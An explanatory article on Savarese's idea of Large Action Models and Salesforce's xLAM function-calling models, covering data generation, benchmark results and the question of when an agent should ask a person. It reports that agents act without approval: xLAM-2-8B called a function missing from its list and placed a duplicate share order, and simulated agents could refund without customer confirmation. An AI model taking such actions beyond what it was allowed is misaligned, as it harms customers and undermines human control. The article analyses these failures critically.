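# Silvio Savarese on Large Action Models, and Salesforce's xLAM models

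## Savarese's case for models that act, 2023–2024

A Large Action Model, or LAM, is an AI system that carries out tasks in other software. For example, it files a product return instead of explaining how to file one, as a chatbot would. Silvio Savarese, chief scientist of the business-software company Salesforce, gave these systems that name in 2023, and his research group began releasing xLAM, a family of open models for this work, in 2024. Savarese is also adjunct faculty in computer science at Stanford University, where he was a tenured associate professor until winter 2021, according to Salesforce's profile page *Silvio Savarese*. He joined the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2026.

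The systems he has in mind start from a large language model (LLM), a model trained to predict text. If a customer of an online shop types "please cancel order 4417", an LLM alone can write a polite reply but can't cancel the order. To let the model act, a programmer gives it a list of software functions with a description of each, such as one that looks up an order and another that cancels it. The model then produces a function call (also known as a tool call), a short structured output that names the cancelling function and gives the order number as its argument. An ordinary program runs the call in the shop's customer relationship management (CRM) system, the sales and service software that is Salesforce's main business. The program returns the result to the model, which may make another call or write to the customer. An agent is a model together with the software that lets it pursue a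 goal by taking steps in other systems.

Models that act can make a new kind of mistake. If a model writes 4471 instead of 4417 in a call to cancel an order, the call is still well formed, but it cancels a stranger's order. The call is only text until the program runs it, so the program can show it to a person first. Much of Savarese's writing about safety concerns this chance to check a call before it runs.

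### The 2023 essay

Savarese set out his case in *Toward Actionable Generative AI*, an undated essay on Salesforce's website. Alan Morrison dates it to 2023 in *Large action models and the promise of true agency*, a commentary for the site Data Science Central. The essay was probably online by 16 August 2023, when Salesforce published an interview with Savarese that links to it. However, Salesforce edited the interview page in September 2024 and could have added the link then.

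In Savarese's view, generative AI had automated content creation but left the work around it to people. A marketing team could get copy and images from an LLM, but someone still had to build the campaign. He argued that giving the LLM tools and a goal would change this: "LAMs may soon make it possible to automate entire processes." He considered the shift as large as any in AI over the previous decade. He wanted LAMs to handle repetitive tasks and busywork, and wrote that automation should augment people's abilities rather than try to replace people.

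His marketing example is a single request to send an email that highlights the value of a new chocolate, give the first 100 buyers a coupon for free shipping, and personalise each message. An LLM can write the email, but the rest needs past marketing material, product documents and whatever customer data the company has chosen to share. The coupon shows why writing text isn't enough, because somebody or something has to track purchases and stop at the hundredth.

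The car-buying example involves more of a person's private affairs. The buyer asks for a roomy sedan with a good safety rating, ideally dark, from 2014 or later, with under 90,000 miles, for at most $28,000. The LAM scans car sites and reads reviews by professionals and owners. If a model year is notorious for faulty transmissions, it removes that car from the list or adds a warning. Next it emails or texts private sellers and dealers. Savarese expected that a good LAM "would likely announce that it's an AI". It might also tell the buyer's bank to draw up a loan. As the decision approaches, it asks the buyer for final approval.

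In those last steps, the agent contacts the bank about the loan before the buyer has approved anything. Later in the same essay, Savarese lists an unwanted loan request among the harms of an agent that asks too rarely, but he does not remark on the overlap. The example shows how hard it is to decide when an agent should ask first, since contacting a bank can pass for research but can also commit the buyer to something.

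Savarese was more cautious in an insurance example than in the car-buying one, where the buyer's LAM writes to strangers on its own. After a salesperson's video call with a customer, the LAM summarises the transcript, drafts a follow-up email and finds documents to attach. It then waits for the salesperson to proofread and confirm before the email is sent. It may also detect signs of frustration and refer the customer to a specialist in keeping clients happy.

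Savarese also imagined teams of LAMs, each with its own goal, coordinated by another LAM that would report to the person in charge like a "chief of staff" (a "director" in the August 2023 interview). Some LAMs would exist only to deal with other LAMs. A car dealership's LAM, for example, might field requests from buyers' LAMs and in turn deal with manufacturers' LAMs. He expected such exchanges to run far faster than human ones, and he valued the transparency that would let people evaluate the LAMs' behaviour afterwards. Reviewing a sale afterwards is a weaker safeguard than approving it beforehand, however, because any mistake is found only after the car has been sold.

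The essay's two main examples both begin with a user's request. In the interview, Savarese also looked forward to LAMs that would detect and solve problems "all on their own, without prompts". The actions of such an agent would be harder to review, because there would be no instruction to check them against.

### When an agent should ask

Savarese's safety argument starts from the fact that conditions can change while an agent works. Another buyer may take the car, or the manufacturer may issue a recall. A fixed list of steps is therefore not enough, and he wanted LAMs to understand why one step comes before another. In his example, a cook who is short of eggs for an omelette first has to go to the shop. He expected LAMs to learn this kind of reasoning from human feedback and from records of past work, such as customer-service transcripts and event logs.

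An agent that can revise its plan may revise it badly, so it needs to know when to consult its user. Savarese considered this the mark of a good LAM. Asking too often annoys people and may cancel out the agent's benefit, while asking too rarely leads to serious side effects. His examples were deleting an important email and the unwanted loan. He compared the right balance to the "good instincts" of a personal assistant.

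Savarese then wrote that people already have trouble trusting AI with text and images, and that trusting it with actions is harder. He didn't give a reason, but it is probably that a bad action, unlike a bad paragraph, can't be thrown away after the fact. He considered trust harder still when several LAMs work together, presumably because one system's mistake becomes another's input. He concluded that "even at their most independent" LAMs must keep humans in the loop before they take critical actions, and that people must always be free to control them as tools.

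Savarese's reasoning is sensible, but the commitment it leads to is incomplete because he did not say which actions are critical or who decides. A company could list them in advance, for example all payments and all deletions. If the LAM decides, the safeguard depends on the same judgement it is meant to back up.

Human approval also depends on the human. A small calculation makes the point; the numbers are invented, for illustration only, and the formula is not Savarese's. Let p be the chance that the agent's next action is wrong, L the loss if the wrong action goes ahead, d the chance that the person catches the error, and c the cost of interrupting that person. An agent that acts without asking has an expected loss of p × L. An agent that asks has an expected cost of c + p × (1 − d) × L, since some errors slip past the reviewer. Asking is the cheaper course when

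p × d × L > c

Suppose the error rate is 2%, each error loses $500 and each interruption costs $1. A reviewer who catches every error (d = 1) saves $10 per question on average. A reviewer who clicks "approve" almost by reflex and catches one error in twenty (d = 5%) saves only $0.50, less than the $1 the question costs. The break-even point is d = 10%.

When the stakes are high, even a careless reviewer is worth asking. If the loss is $20,000, the same 5% saves $20 per question. That supports Savarese's decision to reserve approval for critical actions. He may, however, have understated the problem with asking too often, which he described as annoying and disruptive. If people read less carefully as requests pile up, d falls with every trivial question, and they are less likely to check a later, important one properly. Over-asking would then be a safety problem as well as a nuisance. Savarese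 gave no figure for how far d falls in practice, which would have to be measured.

In September 2024, days before Salesforce formally introduced its agent platform Agentforce, Savarese did describe a way to decide when to involve a human. In *Salesforce's Agentforce*, an issue of the newsletter The AI Economy, the journalist Ken Yeung quotes him on attaching confidence values to actions so that the system can escalate low-confidence tasks to a human supervisor. Savarese also mentioned a "trust layer" that blocks undesirable situations, and agents that can explain their decisions.

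Confidence values sort actions by p, the chance that they go wrong. If flagged actions go wrong 20% of the time instead of 2%, and each error loses $500, even the careless reviewer saves $5 for each $1 question. But the system won't ask when it is confident and wrong. The scores also don't account for L, the size of the loss. An agent that is 98% sure it should empty a bank account should still ask. A workable rule needs to sort actions both by how much they matter, as the 2023 essay did, and by how doubtful they are, as the 2024 mechanism does.

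Clara Shih, then head of AI at Salesforce, told The AI Economy that very conservative companies in regulated industries often started with uses that kept a human in the loop. Once they saw good results, those workflows would "graduate" to an agent that serves customers directly. In her account human approval is temporary, whereas Savarese in 2023 treated it as a permanent requirement, at least for critical actions. The two positions are compatible only if the workflows that graduate contain no critical actions or keep a check on them.

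### Assistants, agents and Task Bots

Savarese returned to the subject in *How AI Agents Will Revolutionize the AI Enterprise*, which covers organisation and ethics at greater length. This essay is also undated. Morrison mentions a Savarese post from September 2024, but the phrase he quotes from it, "in pursuit of an assigned goal", comes from a shorter piece, *The Rise of Large Action Models Heralds the Next Wave* (2024), which Salesforce published on 12 September. The corresponding passage in the longer essay reads "a shared organizational goal". The two pieces overlap so heavily that they probably date from around the same time, but only the shorter one is firmly dated to September.

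In the essay, Savarese divides what he calls autonomous AI systems into kinds and uses "agent" more narrowly than usual. An AI Assistant serves one person. It learns that person's habits, expectations and working rhythms, and must keep them private. An AI Agent serves a team or a whole organisation and learns its shared tools and practices. What one copy learns should reach every other copy of that type at once, however many the company runs. Savarese presents this sharing only as a benefit and does not discuss the risk that a bad habit would spread just as quickly.

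Task Bots are simpler than agents. Each does one job behind the scenes, such as retrieving a record, and has little need to converse. In Savarese's example, an assistant follows a salesperson through a month of meetings and keeps track of the details. It hands larger subtasks to agents and single ones to Task Bots. At an IT help desk, agents would handle routine tickets and leave the unusual ones to people. Savarese connects this division of labour to his preference for small, specialised models over the very large ones that make headlines, which is also the reasoning behind xLAM. In the 12 September piece, an assistant invokes an "Action" instead of a Task Bot, and Agentforce uses the same word for the operations an agent can choose from.

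Savarese ranked memory first among the obstacles. An assistant that knows its user must build each exchange on earlier ones, which is difficult because of storage, computing cost, delay and the limits of the algorithms. People remember only a few points from an hour's meeting. He thought assistants would need a similar ability to select what to keep, and called the work on it a long-term effort. Memory also affects safety, because an agent that forgets an important detail can misunderstand what its user wants and act on that misunderstanding.

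Trust in the output matters even more, he writes. He says hallucinations, the confident-sounding false statements that language models produce, tend to occur when a model lacks the information for an accurate answer and does not recognize that it is missing. Continued learning should fill some of these gaps, and he names two other remedies. Confidence scores tell users how much to trust an output, and retrieval-augmented generation supplies the model with relevant documents along with each request.

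Retrieval fits the first half of Savarese's diagnosis well, but the confidence score fits the second half less well. If the model is unaware of the gap in its knowledge, a score it produces itself may be high where it should be low, so the score would have to draw on something else, such as a separate checker. Salesforce's marketing was less careful on this point. The company's announcement of models for Agentforce claims that they "know their own limitations" and so will recognise when to hand a task to a human, although Savarese gives the lack of that ability as a cause of hallucination.

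Savarese mostly asks questions about ethics in the essay. How should agents talk to each other, reach consensus and resolve disputes? How much risk should they tolerate, and how should they trade time against money? How can people scrutinise a decision whose outcome they dislike, and "what does accountability look like" once automation has become this elaborate? He answers none of these questions, but they are good ones, and the one about disputes applies directly to the dealership he imagined in 2023, where the two sides' systems aim for different prices.

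He makes two firm demands. The first is that "human management should always be the bottom line" in how, when and why an organisation deploys agents. His reason is that agents help a team only if its members know about them and trust that the managers are in control. The second is that every interaction with AI be clearly marked as such, and he rejects any attempt to blur the line between human and machine, however well meant. This is stricter than the 2023 essay, in which a LAM would "likely" announce itself. He proposes no mechanism for either demand. Labelling looks easier to carry out, since a company can add a line to every message its software sends, but the essay doesn't address what happens when an assistant's words pass through other systems before a person reads them.

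Managerial control over deployment is also a looser requirement than the one from 2023, which was that a human be consulted before every critical action. A manager can put an agent on the help desk and never see what it does there. The second essay mentions that systems may present "a proposal for approval", but it does not repeat the 2023 requirement.

### The 2023 essay as it now stands

Salesforce has since rewritten the original around that demand, leaving the passage on keeping humans in the loop unchanged, word for word. The page online in December 2026 is titled *What Are Large Action Models (LAMs)?* and still carries Savarese's byline. Compared with a copy from November 2024, it has gained promotions for Agentforce, a question-and-answer section, and a definition of a LAM as generative AI that takes particular actions "based on user queries". The new question-and-answer section lists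 reliability and safety among the challenges and refers to systems that may "independently manage sophisticated digital tasks", but it doesn't mention human approval.

The definition fits poorly with the text around it. A paragraph earlier, Savarese describes agents as software that performs tasks on its own "rather than simply responding to queries from human users". The addition reads like product copy, and his byline alone does not establish that it is his view.

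Salesforce also cut the sentence that began "I've come to call these agents Large-Action Models", which had treated LAMs and agents as the same thing. By September 2024, the term referred to the model inside an agent rather than the whole system. Savarese wrote in his piece that month that LAMs power agents, and Sukhandeep Nahal's Salesforce post *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, published the same month, used the term for the company's new xLAM models.

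## How the first xLAM models were trained and tested, 2024

The xLAM models are narrower than the car-shopping agents that Savarese called LAMs in his 2023 essay. Each is an LLM fine-tuned, or trained further, to output function calls. Two of the developers, Zhu and Liu (2025), define LAMs in their conference slides on *xLAM* as "LLMs trained for actions". A company that wants an agent like those in the essay must still build the software around the model.

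In December 2024, Wang, Yang and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, adopted a similar definition in *Large Action Models*. They describe a LAM as a model that needs an agent system around it to supply observations, tools and memory. Their idea of an action is broader, however, and includes clicking buttons on a screen, moving a robot and writing code as well as calling functions.

The start-up rabbit had used the term differently in January 2024, when it launched the r1, a $199 pocket device. According to rabbit's *introducing r1, a pocket companion that moves AI from words to action*, its LAM learns by watching a person use an app and then repeats the process, without using application programming interfaces (APIs), the functions that a service offers to other programs. An xLAM model, by contrast, can do nothing without a list of functions. Fortune (2024) reported in May that the r1 worked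 with four outside services, including Uber and Spotify, and that reviewers had found it mostly useless. By November, according to Fortune, rabbit had a second version of its LAM that was meant to work on any website.

Some observers doubted that the term "large action model" (LAM) meant much, since it covered such different products. Little Miss Data's blog post *Large Action Models* suggested that the term might come to mean any language model that can act through an interface. Gradient Flow's newsletter article *The Next Generation of AI Agents* described teams wondering whether LAMs are just chains of tools "wrapped in new marketing".

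Every xLAM model started as an open language model from DeepSeek or Mistral and still has a language model's architecture, but the extra training changed what the models could do. In June 2024, one of the DeepSeek models ranked 45th on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public benchmark of how accurately models choose and fill in function calls, with 40.41%. After Salesforce's researchers fine-tuned it, it ranked sixth with 85.65%. "Large Action Model" is a fair name for a model trained this way, as long as it isn't taken to mean a new architecture.

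### Preparing the data

Zhang, Lan and colleagues introduced the xLAM family in *xLAM* (September 2024). They started with other researchers' published records of agents at work, which came in many layouts, and converted them all to one. Each record contains a task instruction, the available functions, the required output format, a few examples, the user's request and a series of steps. Each step contains the model's reasoning, its function calls, the results and any reply from the user.

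A model trained on a single layout may learn the layout instead of the task. The team therefore shuffled the order of the functions, the details within each function and the sections of the prompt. It had LLMs rephrase the instructions, then checked that LLMs could still produce correct calls from the new wording. It also prepared 15 output formats so that a model would learn to use whichever format the prompt specified.

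Next the team looked for errors. Some records called functions that were not on the list, or gave arguments that a function did not have. A simple program can find both errors by comparing names. Other records had the right value in the wrong type, such as a list written as a string, which the team could usually convert. Invented values were harder to find, because a made-up date looks like a real one, so the team used LLMs to compare each value with the user's request and the earlier results. LLMs also rated the reasoning, and people checked a sample of the ratings.

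Most of the public data also contained calls that nobody had verified by running them, and most examples needed only one call. To get better data, the team used a method that Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2024) had published in June in *APIGen*, with Savarese as a co-author. They started from ToolBench, a collection of 16,464 web APIs, and discarded those that were broken, badly documented or took no arguments. They added 134 Python functions to the remaining 3,539, for a total of 3,673 functions in 21 categories, such as education and sports. LLMs then wrote user requests and matching calls, including requests that need several calls at once.

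### Three checks on a call

Each generated example had to pass three checks. Suppose a user wants today's weather in Palo Alto and Paris, and the only function on offer is get_weather, which takes a city and a day. The correct answer consists of two calls. (The request follows an example by Liu and colleagues; the errors below are invented.)

The format check tests whether a program can read the answer and whether the functions and arguments in the answer exist. It would reject a call to get_forecast, because that function is not on the list.

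The execution check runs the calls. If a call gives the day as a number where the weather service expects a word, the service returns an error and the check rejects the example.

In the semantic check, another LLM receives the request, the available functions and the results, and judges whether they match. An answer that calls get_weather only for Palo Alto would run without errors, but the judge should reject it because it leaves out half of the request.

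The two strongest generating models made 80,000 attempts between them, and 60,043 passed all three checks. The format check removed 2,497, the execution check 8,432 and the final, semantic check 9,028. The semantic check removed the most because many calls ran without an error but did not do what the user wanted. Weaker generators did much worse, and only 34% of the examples from one of them passed. When Liu and colleagues put rejected examples back into the training data, BFCL scores fell, especially for the smaller of their two models.

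They publicly released the roughly 60,000 examples, and Zhang and colleagues gave the same number for xLAM in 2024. In the NAACL conference version of *xLAM*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2025) gave the number as 50,000 without explaining the change.

None of the three checks covers permission. Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to cancel order 4417, which belongs to somebody else. The call to cancel it passes all three checks because it names a real function, runs without an error and does what the customer asked. The semantic check only compares the call with the request, and the record format has no field for who is asking or what that person is allowed to do.

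The APIGen examples also give a model no practice in asking the user anything before it acts, because in 2024 the method covered only single-turn requests and every answer was a function call. The rest of the training data allowed for conversation. In an example from the xLAM paper's appendix, a user wants the latest on wildfires in California. The model asks for a search radius, the user answers 50 miles, and the model makes the call. The radius was an optional argument, so the model could have made the call without asking. It was also asking for information, not for the approval that Savarese wanted before critical actions.

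### Training and the five models

Training had two stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning, adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the recorded answer to each example input more likely. The second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same input. It makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with a penalty to limit how far the model's behaviour moves from where it was at the start of this stage.

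DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so what the model learns depends on the pairs. If the preferred answer asked for confirmation and the rejected one went ahead, the model would learn to ask before acting. Zhang and colleagues took their rejected answers from less powerful models and had people check a sample. Going by their description, the models learned to prefer good answers to poor ones. They mention no pairs about when to ask for confirmation.

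The team made three general models and two specialized for function calling. To preserve broader skills, the team included general instruction data, such as ordinary dialogue, as 20% to 30% of the training set. Half of the training data for the function-calling models came from APIGen. Training took between 6 and 40 hours. The table lists the five models with their results on BFCL version 2, as of 3 September 2024. Context length is the amount of text a model can handle at once, measured in word fragments called tokens.

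| Model | Base model | Parameters | Context length | Type | BFCL v2 score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM-1b-fc-r | DeepSeek-Coder 1B | 1.35 billion | 16,000 | Function calling | 75.43% | 32 |
| xLAM-7b-fc-r | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 6.91 billion | 4,000 | Function calling | 80.18% | 17 |
| xLAM-7b-r | Mistral 7B | 7.24 billion | 32,000 | General | 80.33% | 14 |
| xLAM-8x7b-r | Mixtral 8x7B | 46.7 billion | 32,000 | General | 83.38% | 6 |
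| xLAM-8x22b-r | Mixtral 8x22B | 141 billion | 64,000 | General | 87.31% | 1 |

The two largest are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The two specialist models are small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

### First place on BFCL

BFCL grades many calls without running them. A program converts each call into an abstract syntax tree, a structured breakdown of its parts, then checks the function name, the arguments and their types against a reference (Patil, Mao and colleagues, *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, 2025). In 2024 the benchmark also ran some calls to see whether they worked.

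Two further categories, relevance and irrelevance, test whether a model calls a function when one fits the request and makes no call when none does. In an irrelevance case, for example, a user asks for the area of a triangle, but the only available function computes body mass index.

Version 2 of BFCL added requests contributed by users. Zhang and colleagues had trained all five models before these requests came out, so the models could not have memorised them. The training data still resembled the test in form, because Liu and colleagues had modelled their request types on BFCL's categories.

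xLAM-8x22b-r came first with 87.31%, ahead of a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 with 85.79%. Zhang and colleagues call the overall score a weighted average, but for both models it equals the plain average of the ten category scores. A small category therefore counts as much as a large one. In a GitHub discussion, *How should we calculate the overall accuracy for V2-Live dataset?*, the benchmark's co-author Huanzhi Mao counts 875 irrelevance cases among the user-contributed requests, but only 41 relevance cases. The winner's 97.56% on relevance corresponds to 40 correct out of 41.

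xLAM-8x22b-r scored 74.96% on irrelevance, meaning that it called a function in about a quarter of the cases where none fitted. That is a worrying rate for a model that might have access to a customer's orders. GPT-4 did worse, with 61.35%, and the gap was the largest of the four category leads that put xLAM-8x22b-r in first place. xLAM-8x22b-r trailed GPT-4 in five categories and tied in one.

A high overall rank is little evidence that a model will refrain from calling a function when none is suitable. One setting of Mistral Large ranked 18th of 55 despite scoring 0.34% on irrelevance, meaning it almost always called a function in such cases. A version of GPT-4o had the best irrelevance score, 89.56%, but ranked 39th. It was overcautious, recognising a suitable function in only 53.66% of the relevance cases.

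Comparisons with particular rivals also depend on how the testers ran them. Zhang and colleagues highlight that their smallest model, with 75.43%, beat the much larger Claude 3 Opus, which scored 61.89% in function-calling mode. With a customised prompt, Claude scored 80.88%. They do note the mode, but Salesforce was less careful in its launch post, which said that the 7B specialist outperforms GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on version 1 of the benchmark. In the June 2024 results of Liu and colleagues, that model was behind one version of GPT-4 and behind Claude 3 Opus with a prompt.

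BFCL is now in its fourth version, which also covers long conversations, web search and memory. *TOUMAII* (2026) reports that, on this version, a small IBM model scores 87.04% on single-turn requests of the kind BFCL originally tested, but only 23.00% on multi-turn tasks.

### Results on longer tasks

The other three benchmarks required several steps per task, and the results were more mixed.

Webshop simulates an online shop and has about 250 test cases. xLAM-7b-r had the highest success rate, 0.414, compared with 0.375 for GPT-4. The difference is about ten tasks, which could easily be chance. The larger xLAM models did slightly worse than xLAM-7b-r, and xLAM-8x22b-r scored 0.390, barely above the 0.383 of the Mixtral model it was based on.

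ToolQuery has 60 tasks in which a model looks up information about weather, films or academic research. GPT-4 came first with 45 tasks solved (0.750), and the two largest xLAM models tied for second with 41 (0.683). The gains from fine-tuning were much bigger here. Mixtral 8x7B solved 10 tasks, and the xLAM model based on it solved 41. For the 8x22B model, the number rose from 24 to 41.

Zhang and colleagues then repeated ToolQuery with prompts in their own unified format. xLAM-8x22b-r rose to 0.733, while GPT-4 fell to 0.566 and GPT-4o fell from 0.633 to 0.366. The researchers attribute xLAM's consistency to its training on that format, so the test somewhat favored xLAM. xLAM-8x7b-r still fell from 0.683 to 0.533, so the consistency did not hold across the whole family.

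ToolBench has around 1,000 test cases, and GPT-4 judges whether the final answer deals with the user's request. The two xLAM models tested passed between 53% and 59% of cases. They beat GPT-4 in the two settings with unseen tools and trailed it slightly in the one with familiar tools. The flagship has no result because the ToolBench server was down. APIGen took most of its functions from ToolBench's collection, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they kept the "unseen" tools out of the training data, so the wins with unseen tools deserve some caution.

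The team also trained 7B models on three versions of the data to test how much its data preparation helped. Compared with the raw data, the unified and augmented version improved results by 2.3% on ToolBench, 5.8% on Webshop and 18.3% on ToolQuery. Removing errors added another 23.4% on ToolQuery. These figures appear to be percentage points, which would make the ToolQuery gains 11 and then 14 tasks out of 60. This is good evidence that careful data preparation improves results, at least on tasks that involve looking up information.

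### Harmful and unauthorised actions

No test in the xLAM paper or its appendix checks whether a model will carry out a harmful or unauthorised action. BFCL measures whether a function call is correct and whether any call is appropriate. Webshop tests whether the model can shop, and ToolQuery and ToolBench test whether it can use tools to satisfy a request. BFCL's irrelevance cases, in which no available function suits the request, come closest, but they would not catch a customer using the model to cancel a stranger's order, because a suitable function exists for that request.

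The paper's closest thing to a safety measure is a data filter. In the 2024 version, Zhang and colleagues report removing "inappropriate contents" from the general instruction data. The conference version's limitations section discusses slow data generation and the cost of running more benchmarks, but not safety. By contrast, Wang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers must test a LAM's safety before deployment because a wrong action can have serious consequences.

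Savarese is one of the 2024 paper's 22 authors and one of its three corresponding authors, who answer questions about the work. The paper does not contradict his 2023 rule on human approval, since a company can enforce that rule in the program that runs the calls. But a customer can't learn from the paper's scores whether the finished agent will ask for approval when it should. Salesforce's launch post, a piece of product writing, doesn't mention this difference. It says that such transactions often update critical data, then promises that xLAM "ensures actions are executed with precision".

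## Multi-turn models and the problem of reliability, 2025

Salesforce built the first xLAM models assuming that a customer's request would contain everything needed to carry it out. The company acknowledged this in *xLAM Enters Its Next Era*, a spring 2025 post announcing the second generation, and added that real customers are often vaguer. One of its examples, "I need help with a refund", does not identify the order.

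In 2023 Savarese had described knowing when to ask questions as the mark of a good LAM, yet the first models got little training in it. This was not unusual, since according to *When2Call* (2025), a benchmark of this skill, public training data contains many examples of models calling tools and far fewer of models not calling them. BFCL didn't reward asking either. Its irrelevance test checks only whether a model made a call, so a sensible question scores the same as a useless reply.

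### From blueprint to conversation

*APIGen-MT* (Prabhakar, Liu et al., April 2025), which Savarese co-authored, described a way to produce training conversations in which the agent has to ask the user questions. LLMs tend to fail when they write a whole conversation at once, because each turn depends on the results of earlier calls and one mistake spoils the rest. The researchers therefore decided on the correct outcome first and then simulated the conversation.

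They did this inside τ-bench, a benchmark that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) had built at the company Sierra. It simulates customer service at a shop and an airline, each with a database, a set of functions and a written policy. One of its sample tasks, simplified here, illustrates the method. A customer named Mei Davis wants to return a $54.04 water bottle and get the money back on her credit card.

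In the first step, an LLM produces a blueprint from the shop's functions, parts of its policy and some of its data. The blueprint contains an instruction for the customer, the correct calls and the facts that the agent must tell her. For Davis, the only call that changes the database is return_delivered_order_items, with the order, bottle and card numbers. The agent must also tell her the amount, $54.04.

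Programs then check that the call has the right format, runs in the simulated shop and breaks no policy rule. For instance, the shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so a program can reject a blueprint that returns the bottle and then exchanges a chair from the same order. Next, several LLMs compare the change in the database with the instruction and vote. If Davis had also wanted a refund for a pet bed, they should reject the blueprint. When they reject one, the first LLM gets their reasons and tries again, up to three times for the shop. This feedback raised the share of usable blueprints from 28% to 70%.

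In the second step, one LLM plays Davis and GPT-4o plays the agent, which can't see the blueprint. Davis might open with "I need help with a refund". The agent asks who she is, looks up her orders, asks which item she means, states the amount and the card, and asks her to confirm. Once she agrees, it makes the function call. A program compares the final database with the one the blueprint specifies and checks that the agent mentioned 54.04. The success rate at this step was 67%, and the researchers kept only the successful conversations.

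This filter can miss an agent that acts without the customer's approval. The shop's policy requires the customer's confirmation before a return, but Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their grading doesn't catch an agent that skips this step, since the database ends up the same. Prabhakar and colleagues judge conversations by the same kind of outcome, and they run their policy checks on the blueprint, before any conversation exists. A conversation in which GPT-4o refunded the bottle without asking could therefore end up in the training data. The method teaches a model to ask for missing information, because the agent can't succeed without the order number, but it doesn't ensure that the model learns to ask for approval, which was the subject of Savarese's 2023 rule.

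### The xLAM-2 models

Prabhakar and colleagues made five xLAM-2 models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, by fine-tuning open Llama and Qwen models on these conversations, the older APIGen data and other agent records. The table shows their BFCL version 3 results as of 3 April 2025 and their average success rates on τ-bench. GPT-4o's BFCL scores are for function-calling mode, and those of o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, are for a customised prompt.

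| Model | BFCL v3 overall (rank) | BFCL v3 multi-turn | BFCL v3 irrelevance | τ-bench shop | τ-bench airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM-2-70b-fc-r | 78.19% (1) | 75.12% | 78.74% | 67.1% | 45.2% |
| xLAM-2-32b-fc-r | 75.83% (2) | 66.38% | 76.25% | 64.3% | 45.0% |
| xLAM-2-8b-fc-r | 72.83% (4) | 69.25% | 64.11% | 58.2% | 35.2% |
| xLAM-2-3b-fc-r | 65.11% (14) | 56.00% | 57.94% | 44.4% | 32.0% |
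| xLAM-2-1b-fc-r | 58.90% (36) | 43.12% | 56.87% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 69.58% (7) | 41.00% | 83.15% | 62.8% | 43.0% |
| o1 | 67.87% (11) | 36.00% | 87.78% | 73.5% | 54.2% |

The multi-turn scores are impressive, with even the 1B model beating GPT-4o and o1. But all five models did worse than both OpenAI models on irrelevance, and the two smallest called a function in more than 40% of the cases where none fitted. The paper nevertheless credits the family with "strong hallucination detection", citing the 3B model's 94.44% on relevance. A model that calls functions too readily also does well on relevance, and that category seems to have only 18 cases, since every score listed is a multiple of one-eighteenth.

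On τ-bench, the 70B model averaged 56.2% across the two domains, ahead of GPT-4o's 52.9% but behind o1's 63.9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 59.8%, or 69.8% with an optimised prompt. Salesforce claimed in its product announcement that the xLAM family outperforms GPT-4o and a preview of GPT-4.5 on "key benchmarks for enterprise agents", but only the three largest models did so on BFCL's overall score.

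Salesforce also trained the xLAM-2 models on τ-bench's own functions and policies, although with newly written tasks. Their scores are good evidence that this training works for a business whose functions and policies were used in training, but a company that wants to use the models with different ones needs other tests.

### Tests by other researchers

*RODS* (2026), which proposes a rival training method, disregards xLAM-2-8B's shop and airline scores in a test of unfamiliar tasks for this reason. In a telecoms domain that was new to it, the model scored 12.5%, compared with 22.5% for the Llama model it started from. It beat the Llama model on several other unfamiliar tests, but with very low scores, such as 5.0% against 2.5% on web search.

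The first generation had shown a similar weakness. In *Hammer*, Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024), from the phone maker OPPO and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, replaced the names of functions and arguments in a test set with random strings. The descriptions still explained what each function did, but the 1B xLAM model's score dropped sharply, evidently because the model had relied on the names. Relying on names is risky in business, because a function called fetch_data may read a customer database at one company and contact an outside service at another.

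Lin and colleagues were promoting their own Hammer models, but the results of their remedy support their diagnosis. They took Salesforce's 60,000 public examples, hid the names during training and added 7,500 examples in which no function fits. The resulting model's performance fell much less when the names were hidden in testing. They also found that small models trained on the Salesforce examples got worse at detecting when no function fitted as they got better at calling functions. The xLAM-2 training mix still includes APIGen data, which may partly explain the weak irrelevance scores. Prabhakar and colleagues report results only on BFCL and τ-bench, so it is unclear whether xLAM-2 still depends on names.

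A more troubling failure appears in *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026). In one BFCL scenario, a user asks a trading agent to buy Tesla shares, but the function for placing orders is missing from the agent's list. xLAM-2-8B looked up the account and the share price and then called the missing function anyway, for 150 shares at $667.92. When the benchmark restored the function at the next turn, the model called it again and created a duplicate order, worth about $100,000. Of 78 xLAM failures that the researchers audited in tests with a missing function, 92.3% followed this pattern. (That is a share of the failures, not of all attempts.)

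To keep an agent built on this model from using a function, developers must leave the function off the list and also make the program that runs the calls refuse any function that isn't listed. This check is easy to build and doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

### Why average success misleads

Most of these scores are averages, and an average may not show how predictable an agent's failures are, which is what a company most needs to know. Suppose two agents each succeed 80% of the time across ten kinds of task. One always handles eight kinds correctly and always fails at the other two, so the company can give those two to people. The other fails one time in five at every kind of task, and nobody can tell in advance which customers will be affected.

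Yao and colleagues introduced a measure that separates the two agents. They call it pass^k, the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds c times in n trials of a task, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain only successes. With 4 successes in 5 trials, pass^1 is 4/5, or 0.8. For k = 3 there are ten possible groups and four of them contain only successes, so pass^3 is 0.4. The first agent in the example above would keep its 0.8 at any k, while the second would drop to about half.

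A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same 4 successes in 5 trials, pass@3 is 1. It suits a programmer who can test several drafts and keep the one that works, but a customer whose refund went to the wrong card doesn't benefit if other attempts would have succeeded.

In the original τ-bench tests, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.61 to the eighth power), so GPT-4o must have been dependable on some tasks and erratic on others. A company could find the dependable tasks by repeated testing and automate those first.

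Reliability also falls within a single attempt as tasks get longer. If a task has ten independent steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time.

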